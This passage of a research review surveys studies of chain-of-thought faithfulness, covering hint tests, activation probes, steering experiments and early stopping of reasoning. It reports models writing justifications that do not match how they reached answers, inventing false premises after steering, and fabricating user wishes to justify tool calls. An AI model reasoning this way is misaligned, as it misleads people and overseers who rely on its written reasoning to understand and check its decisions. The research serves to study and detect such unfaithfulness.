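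One pair of questions compared the Ajay River in India with Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts, and its reasoning in the example shown was based on the hemispheres. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it incorrectly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts, and its reasoning in the example shown was that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

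The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two questions and its errors matched its general preference for yes or no on that type of question. The rate was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Reasoning models had much lower rates, with 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget. The researchers estimate that about 2% of the questions were still ambiguous, so the lowest rates may not reflect unfaithful reasoning at all.

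The models may be biased towards yes or no before they reason, and then write a justification. Alternatively, the order of the names may affect which facts a model recalls, and the answer may follow from those facts. In a typical model, about 52% of the unfaithful pairs involved inconsistent facts without a change of argument, and different recall might explain many of these. It cannot explain the 18% in which the model used the same facts but its argument changed.

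Arcuschin and colleagues also found correct answers that the written steps did not support. One problem was to find every n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode off, tried a single example for n = 2, wrote that it had carefully examined the constraints, and correctly concluded that only n = 1 works. In a separate conversation, the same model judged that step invalid.

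### When the model needs the text

Most of the evidence that written reasoning does not affect the answer comes from questions a model can answer immediately. On harder questions, the answer depends much more on the reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) made DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b answer before they had finished reasoning. On a corrected version of MMLU, these early answers usually matched the final ones from the beginning. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, agreement with the final answers started near chance and rose gradually as the models reasoned.

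A second model read the unfinished chains and tried to identify the answer each had reached. On GPQA Diamond, its success rate and that of DeepSeek-R1's forced answers rose almost together, with a gap of 0.010 on the researchers' scale. On MMLU the gap was 0.505, because the forced answers were good long before the text revealed them. For gpt-oss-120b, the gap was 0.334 on MMLU and still 0.185 on GPQA Diamond, so even on hard questions this model could, to some extent, give good answers before its text revealed them.

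The hint tests show a similar difference. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that a model can use a simple hint in a single pass, without needing to write about it. METR therefore made hints that take some work to use, such as a note giving the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. It attached them to mathematics problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts, and told the models to use the hints.

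METR examined 21,272 chains from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B, all involving hints that the models could not work out without writing. In only three did a model possibly use the hint without either mentioning it or showing the main steps of working it out. This standard is lenient, since a chain that went through the right calculation but attributed it to a dream would pass. The models did not reliably meet a stricter standard that required them to acknowledge the hint, even when the hint was complex.

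Stronger models can work out more without writing the steps down, so a later model may be able to use a hint without written steps even if Claude Opus 4 had to write them out.

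## Reading the answer from activations before it is written

Stopping a model partway through its reasoning shows what it would answer at that point, but the model may work out that answer only after the interruption. Researchers can instead leave the reasoning alone and train a probe to predict the final answer from the activations. If the probe succeeds before the model has written anything, some information related to the answer was already there. What this proves depends on what the probe has found:

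- A leaning is an early preference for one answer, which later reasoning may strengthen or overturn.
- A prediction of success concerns whether the model will be right, and may contain nothing about what the answer is.
- A commitment is the point after which the model's answer no longer changes.

*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) distinguishes predicting a model's success from identifying its commitment, the point at which its own preference becomes stable, whether or not it is right. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) measures commitment on multiple-choice questions by scoring every option after 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the reasoning and finding the first checkpoint from which the final choice stays in the lead. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images, had settled on the wrong option by the halfway point in 33.8% of the questions it got wrong. Researchers can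 apply such a definition only in hindsight, because it depends on the model's later preferences and final choice.

### How a probe works and what steering adds

To build a probe for yes-or-no questions, researchers run the model on several hundred of them. For each question they record the activation vector at one layer and one token, along with the answer the model eventually gave. The simplest probe is the difference between two averages:

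w = (average vector when the model went on to answer yes) − (average vector when it went on to answer no).

For a new question, the probe scores how closely the activation vector points in the direction of w. A high score predicts that the model will answer yes. Because the probe is trained on the model's own answers, including wrong ones, it predicts the model's answer rather than the correct one.

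A common measure of a probe's quality is the AUC, the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random question the model answered with yes than to a random question it answered with no. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1. A probe cannot get a high AUC just because the model says yes most of the time.

Even a perfect AUC shows only a correlation. To test whether the direction w influences the answer, researchers steer the model by changing its activations from x to

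x′ = x + αw

and letting it continue. A positive α pushes towards yes and a negative one towards no. Since any large enough change can derail a model, a fair test also adds random vectors of the same length at right angles to w. A model that the change has reduced to guessing will switch its answer about half the time, so steering along w has to do clearly better than steering in a random direction.

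### Answers readable before the first step

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, applied both methods to two Gemma 2 models and three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each prompt contained four worked examples and a question, and ended with "Let's think step by step:". The probe read the activations at the colon, the last token before the model's own reasoning. They trained it on 500 questions and tested it on another 500. They shuffled which option was A and which was B so that the probe had to detect the answer's meaning rather than its letter.

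The models were asked whether a sentence contained an anachronism (such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima), whether an action was socially acceptable, whether a sentence about sport was plausible, and whether a statement was consistent with a few clues about the order of three objects.

| Task | Average gain in accuracy from written steps | AUC of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 1.2 points | 0.988 to 1.000 |
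| Social behaviour | −0.2 points | 0.993 to 0.998 |
| Sport | 9.4 points | 0.808 to 0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 9.7 points | 0.688 to 0.878 |

Outside logical deduction, only one AUC fell below 0.9. Cox and colleagues say the results on logical deduction were weaker because the models need to write out steps to reach the answer, so it does not yet exist at the colon.

Their own figures support this explanation only loosely. Written steps helped almost as much with sport, where most probes did well. On logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning (24.2 points) and also had the best probe, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the worst. The 2B model got only 62% right with or without reasoning, so its probe may have been weak because the model's activations held little information about the answer at any point.

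Most of the time, the models did not need the reasoning to reach their answer. When the researchers replaced it with three dots, the models changed their answer in at most 20% of cases in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But misleading reasoning could still change an answer that the probes had found in advance. When the researchers inserted such reasoning, the models changed 52 to 78% of their answers about anachronisms, a task on which the probes were nearly perfect.

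Steering along w changed more answers than steering in a random direction for every model and task. The contrast was clearest in the larger models, because random vectors affected them less. Cox and colleagues do not think that w represents "my answer is yes", because translating it into vocabulary scores tended to produce general concepts such as "impossible". Before reasoning, the models may already represent that a sentence describes something impossible, which is enough for a probe to predict the answer.

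### False reasons for a steered answer

Steering also changed the reasoning that the models wrote before the answer. Without steering, one model stated a true fact about the footballer Lionel Messi and answered a question about him correctly. After steering towards yes, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and gave the opposite answer. In a puzzle about the price of fruit, another steered model correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest, then answered that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible.

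The researchers had GPT-5-mini classify reasoning that ended in a steered wrong answer. In a random sample of 200 cases:

- 47 contained a false premise that supported the conclusion, as in the Messi example.
- 40 had true premises and a conclusion that did not follow, as with the limes.
- 108 had both faults.
- 5 counted as sound, which must be an error by the grader, since all the answers were wrong.

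When GPT-5-mini graded the same cases again, it gave the same label 81.5% of the time.

Cox and colleagues argue that a model that writes well-chosen false premises can still reason, because it has to find a falsehood that fits the conclusion it will reach. This is convincing for the Messi example, but more than half of the sample was incoherent. They also argue that if the conclusion contradicts the written premises, steering must have changed the answer directly rather than through the text. However, they added the vector at every token after the prompt, including those of the answer, so the vector may simply have pushed the model towards a different last word. They acknowledge this and say a future test could stop steering before the answer begins.

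All five models predate training for long reasoning. When the researchers repeated the experiment on OpenAI's reasoning model gpt-oss-20b, the AUC exceeded 0.9 only on the anachronisms task. Even on that task, steering changed barely more answers than random vectors did. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning makes the answer depend more on the written chain of thought.

### Whether to call a tool

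Steering has worked better on reasoning models when they are choosing whether to use a software tool. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, gave Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B requests along with descriptions of available tools, such as a weather service. Sometimes no tool suited the request, or the user had left out necessary information.

A probe at the last token before the reasoning predicted with an AUC above 0.9 whether the model would call a tool, on both benchmarks and for both models. The decision became harder to read about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then easier again, and was almost perfectly readable at the end. The probe's predictions before the reasoning and at its end matched more than 80% of the time, so the early signal showed a strong leaning that sometimes changed during the reasoning.

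According to the paper's abstract, steering changed the decision in 7 to 79% of examples. The table shows the percentages at the strongest setting with reasoning switched on, each based on 100 examples.

| Model and benchmark | From calling a tool to not calling one | From not calling a tool to calling one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26 | 53 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11 | 21 |
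| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58 | 79 |

A vector of similar strength from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions at all, so the effect was specific to this direction.

In one example, a user asked Qwen to play "Baby Shark" when the only tool was a volume control. Qwen normally replied that it couldn't play songs. With steering, it wrote that the request wasn't about volume, but then reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. On When2Call, two other models used as graders agreed on how to classify 58 of the cases in which steering made Qwen call a tool. In 53 of them, Qwen invented a fact, a default value or a wish of the user's to justify the call.

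These results do not show that the models had decided before they reasoned. Esakkiraja and colleagues kept adding the vector while the model was writing, and Qwen was easier to steer with reasoning on (26 to 62%) than with it off (18 to 29%). If steering had only replaced a finished decision, reasoning should not have made it more effective. The reasoning text seems to have carried part of the effect, or longer replies gave the vector more chances to act. The probe might also be detecting that one of the tools fits the request, a fact about the prompt that the model could encode before using it to decide.

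### Predicting success without knowing the answer

David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, trained a probe to predict whether Qwen3-8B would solve a problem from the MATH set. The probe reached an AUC of 0.84 after four reasoning tokens. David takes this as a sign of how early a model commits to an outcome, but the probe may be detecting that a problem looks easy, which four tokens are enough to tell.

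Half of the 1,500 problems came from the easiest two levels and half from the hardest two. Qwen solved 85.1% of the easy ones and 32.1% of the hard ones, so a classifier that knew only which half a problem came from would score about 0.77. The probe scored 0.77 within the easy half and 0.72 within the hard half, so it detected more than which half a problem came from. Replies were limited to 512 tokens, and 566 reached that limit, many probably without giving an answer. The probe may therefore have partly learned to recognise problems that Qwen would not finish within the limit.

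*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) notes that the MATH problems were public before developers trained the models it evaluates, so probes that stop reasoning early may also be partly detecting memorised answer patterns. The probe's success therefore does not mean that Qwen had an answer after four tokens, though the probe remains just as useful for deciding when to send a problem to a stronger model.

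### Reasoning that continues after the answer is readable

Boppana and colleagues tried to predict the final answer throughout the chain of thought, using a probe that combines the activations of all the tokens so far and learns how much to weight each one. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, their best probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer with 88% accuracy, averaged over all positions in the reasoning. Probes that used only one token at a time reached at most 32%, compared with 25% for guessing. So whether an answer can be read from the activations can depend on the kind of probe.

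When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times. The probe's confidence in one option was above 90% before the reasoning began and stayed above that level throughout. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, its confidence in the final answer started at 90% or more and stayed there. Of all the probe results, this comes closest to showing that a model commits to an answer before any reasoning. On the harder questions of GPQA Diamond, the probe improved only gradually, much like the forced answers.

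A probe can be highly confident in an answer that the model later rejects. In a question about the output of a line of Python 3, the probe at first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2. Its confidence rose to 90% while the model went through each option. At step 38, the difference between the two versions came up in the reasoning text, and both the text and the probe switched to another option. A rule that stopped the reasoning at 90% confidence would have kept the wrong answer.

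Remarks such as "wait" were less common in responses where the probe was confident throughout, so they were not just for show. Steps in which the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden insight made up 2.0% of steps in those responses and 4.5% in the others. But these steps did not reliably occur when the probe changed its prediction.

The answer also became readable earlier in larger models. On the same MMLU questions, the probe for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. The full 671-billion-parameter model probably stores more of the facts that MMLU tests, while the small one has to use its written reasoning.

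### Stopping when the probe is sure

If reasoning often continues after the answer is readable, a developer can save money by ending it early. Boppana and colleagues stopped the reasoning once the probe's confidence reached 95% and used its prediction as the answer. The table gives the share of tokens saved and, in brackets, the accuracy as a share of the model's accuracy with full reasoning.

| Model | MMLU | GPQA Diamond |
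|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67.7% (96.7%) | 33.4% (100.8%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.3% (94.9%) | 26.1% (98.2%) |

(The paper's abstract mentions savings of up to 80% on MMLU, but the detailed results give 68%.)

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the sentence at which an answer settles. They stopped three reasoning models after every sentence and recorded pᵢ, the probability of the model's preferred answer after sentence i. The "commitment boundary" is the sentence with the largest increase, pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁. They left out questions that the model got right without reasoning and reasoning chains that had not made it much more confident, so the study covers only answers that formed during the reasoning.

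Most chains had one dominant jump. For gpt-oss-20b on mathematics problems, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the size of the second largest. The dominant jump came, on average, after 13 to 23% of the reasoning for Google's Gemma 4 26B and 43 to 68% for gpt-oss-20b, depending on the benchmark. Before it, many chains passed through one or more temporary answers held with some confidence.

Scalena and colleagues hold that the text after the boundary has no effect on the answer. To test this, they changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition problems. With 20% of the numbers changed, the answer stayed the same in 95% of cases when the changes came after the boundary and in 61% when they came before it. With half of the numbers changed, the figures were 72% and 27%. The later text matters less, but it can still change the answer if it contains enough errors. The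 comparison is also uneven. When the errors came after the boundary, the model could still read the correct reasoning before it. When they came before it, the researchers had cut off everything that followed.

Because the jump comes from forced answers, it might mark only the point where the model can finish the remaining work while answering, rather than a decision.

A probe trained to recognise the boundary made it possible to stop reasoning there without forcing an answer after every sentence. On the MATH-500 problems, the median reduction in reasoning was 35% for gpt-oss-20b, 48% for Qwen3-14B and 55% for Gemma. The probe fired before the boundary in 6%, 2% and 16% of the chains, respectively.

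### Answers that appear only near the end

The tasks where probes find the answer earliest mostly ask for facts or impressions. When a task needs several dependent steps, they usually find the answer late.

*Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024; an earlier version of *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*) compared values that take different numbers of calculations. In "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?", B takes one and A takes two. Before Qwen2.5-7B started writing its steps, probes could read values at least 99% of the time if they needed one calculation, about half the time if they needed two, and 25% of the time for the one value that needed three.

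The 99% figure is doubtful. The 2026 version of the study gives only about half for B. A linear probe may also do some of the arithmetic itself. Suppose the activations contain the two numbers a and b separately, and the probe gives each digit k the score

k(a + b) − k²/2.

For each k, this is a linear function of a and b, and for given a and b it is highest at k = a + b. The probe would then output the sum even if the model had never added the numbers. Some problems contained subtractions, for which the model would first have to combine the minus sign with its number. According to both versions, the two-step value becomes reliably readable only during the written steps.

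Kudo and colleagues also tested whether the early value of B affected the final answer. They replaced the activations at the end of B's equation with those from a problem in which B was different, and the answer changed to match in all 2,000 cases. The replaced activations included those of the changed number itself, so this does not show that the model had already computed B. When they repeated the replacement but forced the model to keep the original written steps, the answer followed those steps in all 2,000 cases, so the early activations affected the answer only through what the model wrote.

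Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained probes for 12 tasks on two models, Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that they had trained on these tasks with reinforcement learning. In the parity task, the model counts through a list in writing to determine whether a certain digit occurs an even or odd number of times. The probe's probability for the smaller model's final answer was 0.49, 0.51, 0.51 and 0.97 after each of the last four digits in turn. The probe was still at chance with one digit left to count, even though that digit was visible in the prompt. In another task, the model had to follow links to find out whether two points were connected, and the probe could predict the answer only after the model had traced the whole path.

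For questions about common sense and general knowledge, the probe detected an early signal of the answer, as in Boppana's experiments. Xu and colleagues call this signal a vague impression rather than the result of a plan, because on almost all tasks the probe predicted the right answer less often than Qwen3-32B gave it when answering immediately. This comparison is weak evidence because the probe is a small network that reads one layer and may miss information that the model can use.

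The models' activations contained little information about the rest of the reasoning. The probe's top five guesses for the second token ahead included the correct token just over half the time, and accuracy was lower for later tokens. At the start of the reasoning, probes could not reliably predict its length, except on tasks where that length simply depends on the length of the question.

Even so, the early signal can show when reasoning is unnecessary. Xu and colleagues let Qwen3-32B write five tokens and skipped the rest of its reasoning if the probe was confident enough. With a strict threshold, this happened on 16.2% of commonsense questions, 12.4% of MMLU questions and no parity problems. The average over all tasks was only 2.8%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

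Results on word problems support the same conclusion. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), models that eventually solved a GSM8K problem could give the right answer after the first step less than 5% of the time.

### The next word and the final answer

When a model compares several candidates in writing, its activations just before each name must contain the information needed to produce that name. A probe trained to find the final answer may therefore respond to whichever name comes next. For example, if the final answer will be Ada but the next words are "Ben cannot be the one", a probe that outputs "Ben" is detecting the next word rather than a decision.

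Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this with puzzles in which every candidate plays the same role in the question, so surface features don't reveal the answer. In cases where the model named a wrong candidate before it had named the right one, they trained two probes of the same kind at the token just before the first wrong candidate. One probe predicted the candidate about to appear, and the other predicted the final answer. The table shows the percentage each probe got right, with chance level in brackets.

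| Model | Next candidate | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6 (23.4) | 22.1 (18.6) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7 (24.4) | 24.0 (19.2) |

The probes could predict the next candidate almost perfectly but could barely predict the final answer. Qwen solved 98.7% of these puzzles, so a lack of ability doesn't explain why the probes did so poorly on the final answer.

The same probe's accuracy peaked just before the answer was written, as one would expect from a probe that detects the next word. Sixteen tokens before Qwen first wrote the answer in its conclusion, the probe for the final answer was at chance, with 18.2% accuracy. It reached 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before, then fell to 38.9% two tokens after. The peak can look like the moment of decision, but a probe that detected the decision should have stayed accurate after the answer was written, because the model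 would still have its decision.

In an exploratory test, Han and colleagues replaced Qwen's activations just before one candidate's name with those from just before another's. Qwen then wrote the other name in 70% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, about as often as without the replacement. So information in the activations can strongly affect the next word but have little visible effect on the final answer.

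The researchers tested whether their probe was too weak to find the final answer by adding a signal for that answer to the activations. With the signal at a tenth of full strength, the probe's accuracy for Qwen rose from 22.1% to 31.7%, so the probe could detect this kind of signal. It might still miss a final answer that the model stores in another form.

The result does not hold everywhere. Han and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU with its reasoning mode on, using the type of probe that Boppana's group had used, and found an early signal of the model's final answer. They looked at positions where the next option the model would mention was not its final answer. There, the probe for the next option was 23 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common letter, and the probe for the final answer was 63 points more accurate. Even before the model had mentioned any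 option, the final-answer probe was 40 points above this baseline. When the model's final answer was wrong, the probe predicted that wrong answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12% of the time.

The two experiments differ in model, task, probe and position, and an attempt to vary these separately failed because some of the probes did not learn. Task difficulty is a plausible explanation for the different results. Llama scored at chance on the puzzles when it had to answer immediately, so it probably had no answer for a probe to detect before reasoning. Models can answer many MMLU questions immediately.

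This problem affects Cox's probes less, because they read the token before the reasoning, where the next word is usually not an answer. It makes the late rise that Xu's group observed harder to interpret. Their probe's failure before the last digit is evidence that the answer was not yet in the activations, but its success afterwards may partly reflect that the model was about to write "even" or "odd".

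Han and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports a successful answer probe also train one for the next candidate at the same position and show that the signal for the final answer is not just a signal for the next word. A signal that passes this check could still reflect a tentative answer that later changes. To show that it reflects a decision, researchers would have to change the signal and see the answer change too. Han's group tried this with steering, but the answer did not change in any of 400 attempts, even when they steered right where the model writes the answer. They therefore draw no conclusion from the steering results about when the model decides.
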